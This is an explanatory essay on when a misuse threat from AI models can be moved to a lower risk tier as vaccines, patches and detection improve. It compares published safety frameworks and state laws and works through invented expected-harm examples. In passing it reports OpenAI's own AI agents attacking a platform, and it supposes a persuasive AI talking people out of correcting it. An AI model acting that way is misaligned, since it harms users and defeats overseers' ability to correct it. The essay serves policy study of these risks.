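# When to Lower the Risk Tier of an AI Misuse Threat as Defences Improve

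## What a risk tier is and what it means to lower one

A risk tier is a class to which a developer or a regulator assigns a threat or a model, and it determines which safeguards the model needs. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Since late 2023 the leading developers have published policies, under names such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy", that sort these dangers into risk tiers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies AI risk, compares the policies of twelve companies. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also undertake to define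 measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

To downgrade a threat, a developer or regulator moves it to a lower tier, or off the list, and so requires fewer safeguards. One reason to do this is that defences have improved. If doctors can now treat the disease, or engineers have patched the software, the same attack would do less damage than it would have when the developer set the tier.

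### One case: help for a novice

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) labels one such threshold "High". A model crosses it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold covers, for example, a language model that can coach someone with an undergraduate science degree toward making a known pathogen.

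A risk tier depends on counterfactual uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from the AI compared with other available tools. A model that recites a virology textbook gives a novice no uplift, because the novice could have read the textbook. Measuring uplift therefore requires a baseline, which is what the attacker could do without the model in question. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

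Other developers choose different baselines, and the choice affects how a tier changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, contrasts fixed baselines with moving ones. With a fixed baseline, a model's uplift cannot shrink merely because other AI systems have caught up. The drawback is that a careful developer may hold itself to a standard that its rivals ignore, even when similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. With a moving baseline, the developer compares each model with whatever is already available, as Microsoft does when it counts existing open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each release may then add only a little risk, and these small additions accumulate into what the Forum calls "risk creep".

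Once a model crosses the threshold, safeguards are required. Model safeguards are measures on the AI system itself. OpenAI groups those against malicious users under three claims it might make: that users cannot extract the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it; that monitoring catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale; or that only trustworthy people have access. It also requires security controls against theft, because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) could run it without the company's monitoring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, and similar safeguards: classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations), exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find ways around the protections.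 Societal defences are measures outside the AI system, such as vaccines, patches, screening and disease surveillance.

OpenAI has a further tier, "Critical", for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. Cybersecurity has its own High and Critical levels, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical cyber level for the first time. It did so because of the model's capabilities, without changing the definition of the level. Downgrading a threat, by contrast, takes more than testing, because someone has to decide that the threat now warrants a lower tier.

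### Expected harm and its three terms

Capability is only a stand-in for risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. They note that it also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They add that developers have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too restrictive, since society may have strengthened its defences in the meantime.

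For a single attack route the pieces fit into a short formula:

E[H] = N × P × h

E[H] is the expected harm per year, N the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm that a successful attempt causes.

As an invented example, suppose a group of novices attempts an attack every two years (N = 0.5), succeeds 2% of the time (P = 0.02) and kills 10,000 people when it does (h = 10,000). Expected harm is 100 deaths a year. An unprotected AI model triples the chance of success to 6%, which raises expected harm to 300 deaths a year, so the model accounts for 200 of them. A government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts deaths from a successful attack to 1,000. Expected harm falls to 30 deaths a year with the model and 10 without it. The model is as capable as before and gives the novices as much help, but its contribution has dropped from 200 deaths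 a year to 20, which is the basic argument for lowering the tier.

It is also easy to undo. If the model makes attacks so much easier to attempt that N rises tenfold, expected harm returns to 300.

Different mitigations act on different terms:

| Mitigation | Main term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | P | The attacker gets less useful help |
| Vetting of users | P, sometimes N | Untrusted people must work without the model, and some give up |
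| Monitoring of use | P and N | The developer cuts attackers off partway, and the prospect deters others |
| Security of model weights | P | Thieves cannot run an unprotected copy |
| Software patches, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | P | The attempt fails despite the help |
| Disease surveillance | h | Health authorities respond sooner |
| Vaccines, treatments, data backups | h | Fewer people fall ill, or services return faster |

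The formula has limits that matter for tiering. Its terms are not independent, because attackers respond to defences. A vaccine against one agent may push them toward another, which lowers E[H] for the first and raises it for the second. An expected value also hides how likely and how severe the harm is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected value as a thousand certain deaths, but few governments would treat the two alike. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators who set limits for fatalities more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value.

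Nobody has good numbers for N, P or h, also. The same paper describes risk estimates for AI as highly unreliable. It recommends that companies use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The formula is more useful for tracking which term a defence has changed than for predicting deaths.

Used that way, it shows a difference between published thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers only the creation of a known threat, which is close to P, so a new vaccine would not move a model across it. OpenAI considers the size and reversibility of the harm earlier, among the five criteria it uses to decide which threats to track at all. Anthropic's threshold also requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage, which brings in part of h. Google DeepMind's equivalent, as METR quotes it, depends on additional *expected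 harm* at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI, and so includes all three terms. On a literal reading, better public health could bring a model back below Google's threshold without any change to the policy, whereas OpenAI would have to rewrite its threshold or revisit its list of tracked threats.

### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before a given set of mitigations is counted, and residual risk is what remains after. Developers assess the two at separate points. OpenAI tests what a misuser could do with a model by using a version that almost never refuses and giving it the best supporting software available. This approximates inherent risk with respect to the company's own safeguards. A later document, the Safeguards Report, assesses the residual risk of severe harm. Anthropic also commits to analysing the risk that remains after its mitigations.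 The Frontier Model Forum describes the same sequence across its members, with a first threshold for dangerous capability and a second for whether the model is acceptable to deploy once safeguards are in place. Societal resilience is already a factor in the second judgement.

Inherent and residual risk figures mean little without a list of the mitigations being considered. In the invented example, after the vaccine is introduced, a developer that counts only its own safeguards would put inherent risk at 30 deaths a year, because it treats the vaccine as part of the world in which it releases the model. If its classifiers bring P back down from 6% to 3%, residual risk is 15 deaths a year. A health ministry that counts the vaccine as a mitigation would put inherent risk at 300 deaths a year in the same world, and both assessments would be correct.

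The confusion lets people count a defence twice. A developer might cite the vaccine once to move the threat to a lower tier, and again, in its assessment of residual risk, to defend weaker classifiers within that tier. A related mistake is to cite low residual risk as grounds for removing the classifiers that made it low.

### Three things a developer can lower

People speak of "lowering the tier" for at least three different decisions.

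A developer can move the threat off its list of tracked dangers. OpenAI keeps one list of Tracked Categories, with thresholds and required safeguards, and another of Research Categories, for which it promises further work on threat models and measurement. A threat that moves from the first list to the second loses its capability thresholds, so a test result no longer automatically triggers a safeguard. A threat that leaves both lists may still fall under ordinary usage rules, but the framework no longer requires anyone to measure it.

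The developer can instead keep the threat on the list and relax the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, which means raising the level of ability that triggers it. For instance, a company might decide that help to novices with a now-treatable agent no longer qualifies, and that only help with agents that existing treatments can't treat does. The company would continue testing, but every model between the old threshold and the new one would no longer be subject to the stronger safeguards.

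Alternatively, the company can keep the list and the threshold unchanged but require fewer safeguards for models above the threshold. A model would still count as High, but the company might screen fewer conversations or give more users access to the model's full capability.

These decisions carry different risks if they are wrong. A developer that cuts safeguards still knows that its models have the dangerous ability, and it can restore what it removed. If it removes the threat from its list, it may stop collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Readers can learn little from an announcement that a company has "downgraded" a threat until they know which of these it has done.

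### Changes that resemble a downgrade

Better defences justify a lower tier when N, P or h has fallen since the developer set the tier, the developer can name the defence responsible, and the fall is large enough to offset the loss of the safeguards the developer wants to drop. Several other changes can also lead a developer to report a lower tier.

New evidence may show that people overestimated the danger. Suppose trials find that novices fail at laboratory work no matter how good their instructions are. Then P was always lower than the developer assumed, and the developer may have a sound reason to lower the tier even though no defence has improved. That conclusion holds only as long as the evidence remains valid. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people might later get out of it, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

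A more precise safeguard can look weaker to outsiders. If a company retrains its classifier so that it stops blocking virology students but still blocks the same dangerous requests, users will notice fewer refusals, even though the required protection and the residual risk are unchanged.

Sometimes a company changes what its policy covers, perhaps for good reasons, while the danger stays the same. It may move a threat into a different policy, or decide that a safeguard need not hold against certain attackers. Anthropic (2026) records doing the latter in 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.

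The last of these is a concession to competition. When a rival releases an equally capable model without protections, an attacker can use that one instead, so the careful developer's safeguards prevent less harm than they did. Easing them may be defensible, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so under certain conditions. But total risk has risen in this case, so easing safeguards is nearly the opposite of lowering a tier because defences have improved.

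Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without change logs and stated reasons an observer cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from erosion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This matters for downgrades because a developer that never stated how much risk is acceptable cannot show that better defences have brought a threat below that level.

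Developers have written far more in their published frameworks about raising protection than about lowering it. METR found nine elements common to the policies, including conditions for halting deployment and development, but none of the nine covers relaxing a tier. In the main text of its framework, OpenAI names one circumstance in which it might require less protection, which is when a rival releases a model without protection. Anthropic promises to keep its measures against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust over time. Recent changes also favour stronger protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a revision that followed an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter evidence requirements and models held back from release. The Frontier Model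 Forum mentions periodic review of thresholds but offers no test for deciding when to relax one.

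## Severity and the size of harm that counts

Severity is how much harm results if someone carries out the threat. It is h in the formula for expected harm, and assessors usually measure it in deaths, injuries or money. To use severity in a tier, a developer or legislator has to choose a cut-off, the size of harm at which a threat starts to count. The highest published cut-off is roughly 40 times the lowest when harm is counted in people and 200 times when it is counted in money.

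### The published cut-offs

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. The earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same range for economic damage but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. The figures may change again in the revision that Constantin reported.

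Two American states have set a much lower threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate the developers of the largest models, and they define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

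These laws cover a large harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. California also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York has the same exclusion and does not count a fall in share prices as lost property.

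OpenAI now uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the European code of practice, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. It adds that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and covers SB 53's definition in separate documents. Google DeepMind (2025) refers to expected harm "at severe scale", a phrase that contains no number.

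Suppose a group uses a model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a crowded building, killing 80 people and seriously injuring 300. The 380 casualties are more than seven times California's cut-off but well below OpenAI's threshold of thousands. OpenAI could regard an attack of this size as too small for its Preparedness Framework, but it would still have to address the risk in the framework it publishes for California. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

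| Incident | OpenAI's "severe harm" | The states' "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with 5,000 deaths, after expert-level help from a model | Above | Above |
| Chemical release with 380 dead or seriously injured, after expert-level help from a model | Below | Above |
| Cyberattack with $4 billion of property damage, by a model without human oversight | Below | Above |
| The same cyberattack, with a person directing the model | Below | Outside the definition |

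This gap affects downgrades. If protective measures cut an attack's casualties from 5,000 to 500, the toll falls below OpenAI's threshold but is still ten times the states' threshold. Anyone who claims that a threat is "no longer severe" therefore needs to say which threshold they are using.

Better treatment may also reduce the harm counted by less than expected, because all these definitions except the one in OpenAI's newer framework count deaths and serious injuries together. If an antidote had saved the 80 people who died in the chemical attack but left them seriously injured, the total would still be 380. A defence lowers the total only if it keeps people from both death and serious injury.

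The cut-offs also imply different ratios of money to people harmed. Fifty people and $1 billion give $20 million a person, while the bottom of OpenAI's ranges, taken as 2,000 people and $200 billion, gives $100 million a person. These ratios don't seem to be intended as prices, but under OpenAI's definition a threat that mainly destroys wealth, as most cyberattacks do, has to be larger relative to one that mainly harms people in order to count. A developer that switched definitions would change how cyber threats rank against biological ones, as well as how many threats count.

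### The worst plausible outcome and the average

An attack can have many outcomes, so an assessor who wants a single severity figure has to choose which outcome to use. The two obvious choices are the average outcome and the worst plausible one, and switching between them can reverse how two threats rank.

Chemical and biological weapons are the standard example of how threats differ in the amount of harm they can cause. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the amount released and the number of people nearby limit the harm. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people it first infects, or it can die out after a few cases.

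Suppose, with invented figures, that successful chemical attacks kill 200 people on average and never more than 1,000, while 999 in every 1,000 successful biological attacks kill 20 people each and the remaining one starts an epidemic that kills 100,000. The average biological attack then kills about 120 people. The chemical threat is therefore worse on average, even though the worst plausible biological attack kills a hundred times as many people as the worst plausible chemical attack.

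The average is also very sensitive to the estimated probability of the epidemic. If one biological attack in 100 led to it, instead of one in 1,000, the average would rise from 120 deaths to about 1,020 and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to produce a very broad range rather than a clear line.

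Most published cut-offs rely on the worst plausible outcome. OpenAI requires "a plausible threat model" that would create severe harm, and Anthropic refers to weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" is closer to an average. The worst-case approach is weak because an imaginative assessor can make a catastrophic version of almost any threat seem plausible. OpenAI limits this by requiring an identifiable causal pathway to the harm. Raman and colleagues recommend that assessors weigh the likelihood of each intolerable outcome against its severity, and leave a margin of safety for what they cannot estimate.

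OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritises biological evaluations because biological threats have the higher potential severity. It uses the results as indicators for the whole chemical and biological category, which saves effort. If OpenAI relaxed the biological tests because vaccines had improved, however, it would also lose its main indicator for chemical weapons, which vaccines do nothing to stop.

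Anthropic instead sets separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons. The non-novel threshold covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The novel threshold covers a model that can substitute for scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. For novel weapons, Anthropic extends protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model and promises policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats early. A new treatment for a known disease could weaken the case for the non-novel threshold without affecting the case for the novel one.

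The choice between average and worst case also determines what evidence is needed for a downgrade. In the invented biological example, better hospital care might cut deaths from 20 to 5 in an ordinary attack, which describes 999 of every 1,000 cases. The average would fall only from 120 to 105, and the worst outcome would still be 100,000 deaths. A vaccine that limited the epidemic to 5,000 deaths would bring the average down to 25, even with no effect on ordinary attacks. Good results in ordinary incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether the threat has become less severe in the sense most frameworks use.

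### Whether defences can lower severity

Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 raises a problem because the pandemic's toll depended on lockdowns, hospital care and how quickly vaccines arrived, as well as on the virus. The same virus would have killed fewer people if a vaccine had been ready, but it is unclear whether it would then be less severe, or equally severe and better controlled.

On one view, severity is a fixed property of the threat, so a disease that kills most untreated patients stays severe after doctors learn to cure it. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a threat give this view some support, because they list "severe" separately from "instantaneous or irremediable". If severity already accounted for every remedy, there would be less reason to ask separately whether the harm can be remedied.

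If severity is fixed as the harm a threat would do with no defences, vaccines and software patches cannot lower it. Anyone who wants a lower tier has to argue that the harm has become more treatable, that attackers are easier to detect, or that attacks are less likely to succeed. Defences could never justify a downgrade in a scheme that sorted threats by severity alone. The advantage of a fixed score is that it does not need to change when a stockpile expires or a government cuts its disease surveillance. But assessors have to invent the undefended figure, because nobody has observed a threat without any response. Even in the worst epidemics, people nurse the sick and avoid one another.

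The other answer is that severity means the harm people would actually suffer, given the hospitals, vaccines and backups they have. OpenAI's framework also supports this answer. Its description of the harm behind its Critical biological threshold includes millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards", so the state of the defences is part of the harm described. The state laws also concern deaths and injuries that would really occur.

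On this view, defences can lower severity, so a threat might fall below a cut-off even if the threat itself hasn't changed. But the score then varies by place, because a vaccine stockpile in one country does little for people in another, while the same AI model may be available in both. The score also has to rise again when defences decay, so someone has to keep checking them.

An assessor can also count a defence twice by mixing the two answers. Suppose a disease would kill 5,000 people untreated and 500 with a new treatment. The assessor can record a severity of 5,000 and note separately that the disease is highly treatable, or record only a severity of 500. An assessor who records 500 and then marks the threat down again for being treatable may treat it as if it would kill only 50. That error alone would take the threat from ten times the states' cut-off to just below it.

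A sensible compromise is to score severity against the defences that existed on a stated date and to record later defences under treatability. OpenAI does something similar when it measures uplift against the tools of 2021. The assessor then does not have to imagine a world without medicine, and each new defence can still lower the tier but is counted only once. The date is arbitrary and will become outdated, but readers can see it and object to it.

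### Many small harms

Cybercrime is a hard case for any measure of severity based on single events. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 per complaint. The states' cut-off is some 50,000 times larger than that average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the FBI total as a lower bound and uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is within OpenAI's range of hundreds of billions of dollars, but the reported losses are far below it.

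The state laws count only damage from a single incident, so the annual total is irrelevant. A model that raised cybercrime by 10% would add roughly $50 billion of harm a year, fifty times the laws' dollar cut-off, but might not contribute to any single incident that crosses it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is not limited to single incidents, and its High threshold for cybersecurity is partly about scaling "the volume of existing cyberattacks". Even so, the extra $50 billion would fall short of the hundreds of billions in that definition. OpenAI also excludes some harms that build up gradually, such as persuasion, which it says does not fit the definition.

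Raman and colleagues argue that intolerable risk should include large-scale harm that accumulates across society, as well as single catastrophes. Cybercrime supports their view, because a person who loses their savings is no better off if the thief robbed a million others separately rather than all at once. The objection is that totals depend on how the assessor groups the harms. Fraud added up over enough countries and years will pass any cut-off, while a narrower category, such as fraud against one country's pensioners, might never reach it. The single-incident rule avoids some of this problem, but New York's law does not define a "single incident", so a thousand break-ins through the same software flaw could count as one incident or a thousand.

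The severity of cybercrime is also hard to measure under either answer about defences. If severity is fixed, assessors need to know what cybercrime would cost if nobody defended against it, and no such figure exists. If severity depends on the response, they can use the $500 billion estimate, but it includes spending on security. If companies spent another $60 billion on protection and prevented $50 billion of losses, criminals would do less damage, but the measured harm would rise by $10 billion. A developer that wants to show that defences have made cybercrime less severe should therefore report losses and defence spending separately.

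In their central calculations, Anterola and colleagues hold the harm from each successful attack constant, so total harm grows only because AI raises the number of attacks and, on some routes, their chance of success. For threats like this, a tier needs a cut-off for the harm that AI adds in a year across a named category, as well as one for the worst plausible event. A threat should move down a tier only if it falls below both. Better backups might halve the loss from each successful attack, but if AI triples the number of successful attacks, the annual loss still rises by half.

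## Treatability and whether harm can be undone

Treatability is how far people can prevent, treat or repair the harm once an attack is under way. A remedy that arrives after assessors have scored a threat's severity makes the threat more treatable. Against disease, vaccines protect people who are not yet infected, and drugs help those who are already ill. Neither can reverse a death, so for a lethal threat, treatability can only mean stepping in before people die. Against a cyberattack, a patch closes the flaw on machines that attackers have not yet broken into, and a backup restores lost data and services. A backup does not help when a secret is stolen, because the thief still has a copy.

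Compensation for a financial loss mostly moves the loss to someone else. If a bank refunds a customer who lost $19,000 to a fraudster, the bank bears the loss instead. An assessor who counts hardship to victims will see an improvement, but one who counts total economic damage, as OpenAI's definition of severe harm does, will see none unless somebody recovers the money from the fraudster.

### Whether the remedy reaches people

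A remedy can exist and still help almost nobody. There has to be enough of it, in the right place, before it is too late. For a drug that prevents deaths, a rough formula is:

D = D₀ × (1 − e × c)

D₀ is the number of people who would die without the drug, and D is the number who die with it. c is the share of those D₀ people who get the drug in time, and e is the chance that it then saves them.

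In the earlier example, a disease would kill 5,000 people untreated and 500 with a new treatment. The figure of 500 fits a drug with e = 0.9, but only if everyone gets it in time (c = 1). If hospitals have enough for 60% of patients, and only half of those patients get it in time, then c is 0.3 and 3,650 people die. A better drug, with e = 0.99, would only reduce deaths to 3,515. Delivering the existing drug faster, so that 90% of the supplied patients get it in time, would reduce them to 2,570.

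Coverage also tends to fall as an attack grows. A stockpile of 10,000 courses can treat every patient in an attack that causes 10,000 cases, but only a tenth of them if there are 100,000. Most frameworks judge severity by the worst plausible outcome, so an assessor should estimate c for that outcome too. Combining worst-case severity with coverage from an ordinary outbreak would overstate what the remedy can do.

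AI developers have mostly left treatment out of their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) collects the biological thresholds of six companies, and none of the thresholds mentions treatment. The Forum advises assessors to consider existing protections along the supply chain for producing a threat. Those protections make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a hospital's stock of drugs helps only after an attack has succeeded.

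### The NIH risk groups

Biosafety officials have written treatability into the tiers themselves. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sorts infectious agents by hazard so that laboratories can choose suitable containment. In its guidelines for research with recombinant and synthetic genetic material, NIH (2024) defines four risk groups:

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment |
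|---|---|---|
| 1 | None known | Not mentioned |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available |

Treatability matters most in the choice between Groups 3 and 4. Both contain agents of serious or lethal disease, so a new treatment could be a reason to move an agent from 4 to 3. But in the version of the definitions that Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces, Group 4 agents pose a high risk to both the individual and the community, while Group 3 agents pose a low community risk. A drug that cured patients without slowing the spread of the disease would leave community risk as a reason to keep the agent in Group 4.

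Treatment has less effect on whether a disease belongs in Group 2 or Group 3. Group 2 is for diseases that are "rarely serious", so a lethal disease with a cure could qualify only if officials judged its seriousness in treated patients. Agents can also change groups for reasons other than better medicine. NIH moved West Nile virus to Group 2 in 2024 for consistency with other containment guidance, according to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024).

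The groups are a good precedent for AI tiers, but NIH designed them for laboratory work, where "available" is an easier standard to meet. A laboratory knows which agent it handles and can vaccinate its few staff in advance. After an attack, doctors may have to identify the agent before treating thousands of people. NIH also classifies agents by their effect on a healthy adult, but an attack on a city would also reach people who are more susceptible because they are pregnant, already ill or have weak immune systems. None of the definitions specifies how much of a drug there must be or how quickly patients must get it.

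Double counting is a risk here too. Available treatments help determine an agent's risk group, and NIH lists the availability of a vaccine or treatment again among the factors for choosing containment. That is reasonable if the second entry refers to something local, such as whether the laboratory has vaccinated its workers, but otherwise the same vaccine or treatment lowers the precautions twice.

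NIH is replacing these guidelines. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) proposes keeping the four risk groups but separating a pathogen's characteristics, such as its fatality rate, from its "population impacts", which cover the availability of countermeasures, existing immunity, vulnerable groups and the burden on health care. This is closer to what a misuse tier needs, because overwhelmed hospitals can't deliver even a plentiful drug. NIH also asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents. The final policy is scheduled for fall 2026 (NIH, 2026).

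### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

The last of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a threat, "instantaneous or irremediable", covers treatability. An outcome meets this criterion if people feel its severe harms immediately, or if those harms are inevitable because there are no "feasible measures to remediate" them. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, and the current version of that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has nearly the same wording.

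The "or" makes the criterion hard to fail:

| | No feasible remedy | Feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People feel the harm immediately | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| The harm develops slowly | Meets the criterion | Fails the criterion |

OpenAI requires a tracked threat to meet all five criteria, so failing this one is enough to take a threat off the list. A threat fails it only if the harm is slow and can be remedied. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* shortens the criterion to "irreversible", which would exclude many sudden attacks. For example, if an attack shut down a region's hospitals for a day, until staff restored the backups, most of the damage would be reversible, so the threat might fail the shortened criterion. It would still meet OpenAI's own version, because patients would suffer at once.

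The criterion helps determine when a developer has to act. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the five criteria as picking out capabilities that OpenAI should prepare for in advance. A developer can wait to respond until a harm appears if it develops slowly and people can repair it, but waiting is much more damaging if the harm is sudden or permanent.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts this logic but objects that some harms can stop people from responding. For example, people could in principle correct the effects of a highly persuasive AI, but the AI might convince them that there was nothing to correct. The objection holds even if AI never becomes that persuasive. Every remedy depends on people who are able and willing to apply it, and a cyberattack on hospitals or telephone networks could leave them unable to do so.

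The phrase "once realized" is also unclear, because OpenAI does not say when an outcome counts as realized. If it is when an attacker releases a pathogen, the harm isn't immediate, since people take time to fall ill. Biological threats would then meet the criterion only while no feasible remedy exists, and a good enough vaccine could take them off the list. If the outcome is thousands of deaths, the harm is immediate and cannot be remedied. A vaccine might then prevent enough deaths to make a lethal threat less severe, but it could never make the threat fail this criterion. The first reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI distinguishes the outcome from "its severe harms". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework, and it could settle the question then.

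"Feasible" is vague too. A vaccine that manufacturers could make, but that no government has paid for, is arguably feasible. Given the criterion's purpose, it makes more sense to call a remedy feasible only if people can deliver it at the scale of the attack before most of the harm occurs.

Meta's explanation of its criterion is looser than the criterion itself. Meta gives examples of catastrophic harms that may fall outside its framework, and says that they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Under the criterion, neither feature alone is enough to exclude a harm. The criterion still covers a gradual harm with no remedy and a sudden harm with a partial remedy. If Meta followed the explanation, it could exclude more threats than the criterion permits. Meta also includes "potentially irreversible" effects in its definition of a catastrophic outcome, so it could count the same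 remedy under two criteria.

Meta's list includes at least one threat that its explanation might exclude: large financial losses from long-running scams, in which criminals may groom their victims before taking the money. These losses build up gradually, and banks can refund some of them. Meta may consider the losses permanent, or it may apply the criterion loosely. Either way, Meta says it might remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria.

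### Four difficult cases

Suppose antibiotics cure a bacterial disease if patients start them within two days of the first symptoms. NIH's list gives some reason to think such diseases are manageable, because the copy held by the Weizmann Institute (2019) has no bacteria in Group 4. But if doctors need a day to identify the disease and another day and a half to get the drug to patients, the first patients miss the window by half a day, even though the drug works and the stockpile is full. If health services distributed the drug in one day, those patients would get it just in time. A licensed antibiotic is therefore not enough to justify a lower tier. A realistic exercise in which health services deliver it within the window is better evidence. Whether they can do so in a real attack depends partly on how soon someone notices it.

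No vaccine exists for a novel virus on the day of the attack, but scientists may develop one later, so how treatable the disease is depends on the date. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1,000 people a week for 60 weeks. A vaccine that stopped all deaths from the end of week 40 would save 20,000 of the 60,000, while the same vaccine at the end of week 15 would save 45,000. An AI developer can't know in advance how soon a vaccine for an unknown virus would arrive. Under NIH's draft policy, a new agent does not fall into Group 1 just because it is missing from the list, and where official guidance offers no classification or containment level, NIH must set one before research begins. AI developers could likewise treat an unknown threat as untreatable until someone shows otherwise.

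The gap between having a remedy and using it is clearest with software flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Cyber model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI also sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but a proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers check and release it and the owners of the machines install it. If a million machines have a flaw and owners patch only a fifth of them, 800,000 are still exposed, and attackers can study the published patch to learn where the flaw is.

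OpenAI's criterion handles this case well at first, because a sudden attack stays on the list whether or not a patch exists. But the attack would stay on the list even if every owner installed the patch, so a successful patching campaign could lower the tier only through some other test, such as whether severe harm is still plausible. Even then, the patch would fix only one flaw. OpenAI says its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The threat from a model like that is treatable only if defenders can keep finding and fixing flaws faster than attackers use them.

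The last case is an attack designed to defeat the existing remedy, such as a disease that resists the standard drug or ransomware that destroys the backups. An assessor who rates the threat by its familiar version will wrongly call it treatable. NIH guards against the biological form of this mistake with a separate rule. A laboratory needs the NIH Director's approval before it deliberately gives a microbe a drug resistance that the microbe is not known to acquire naturally, if the change could compromise control of the disease. NIH must first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of comment. The rule applies regardless of the microbe's risk group, so it still covers a microbe placed in a low group because it is treatable.

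Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that the White House has also replaced oversight built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. An AI developer could apply the same idea when lowering a risk tier, by relaxing its safeguards for questions about a treatable disease while keeping the strictest ones for any request that would help someone defeat the treatment. If its classifiers can't reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, the treatment is a weak reason to lower the tier.

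## Detectability and the time it buys

Detectability is how likely people are to notice preparation or an attack, and how soon. The people who notice may work for an AI developer, a DNA supplier, a hospital or the police. Defenders can more easily stop an attack or treat its victims if they notice the threat early, so better detection can be a reason to lower a tier. But people use "detection" for several achievements, which affect different terms of the formula for expected harm, E[H] = N × P × h.

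### Preparation, attack and attacker

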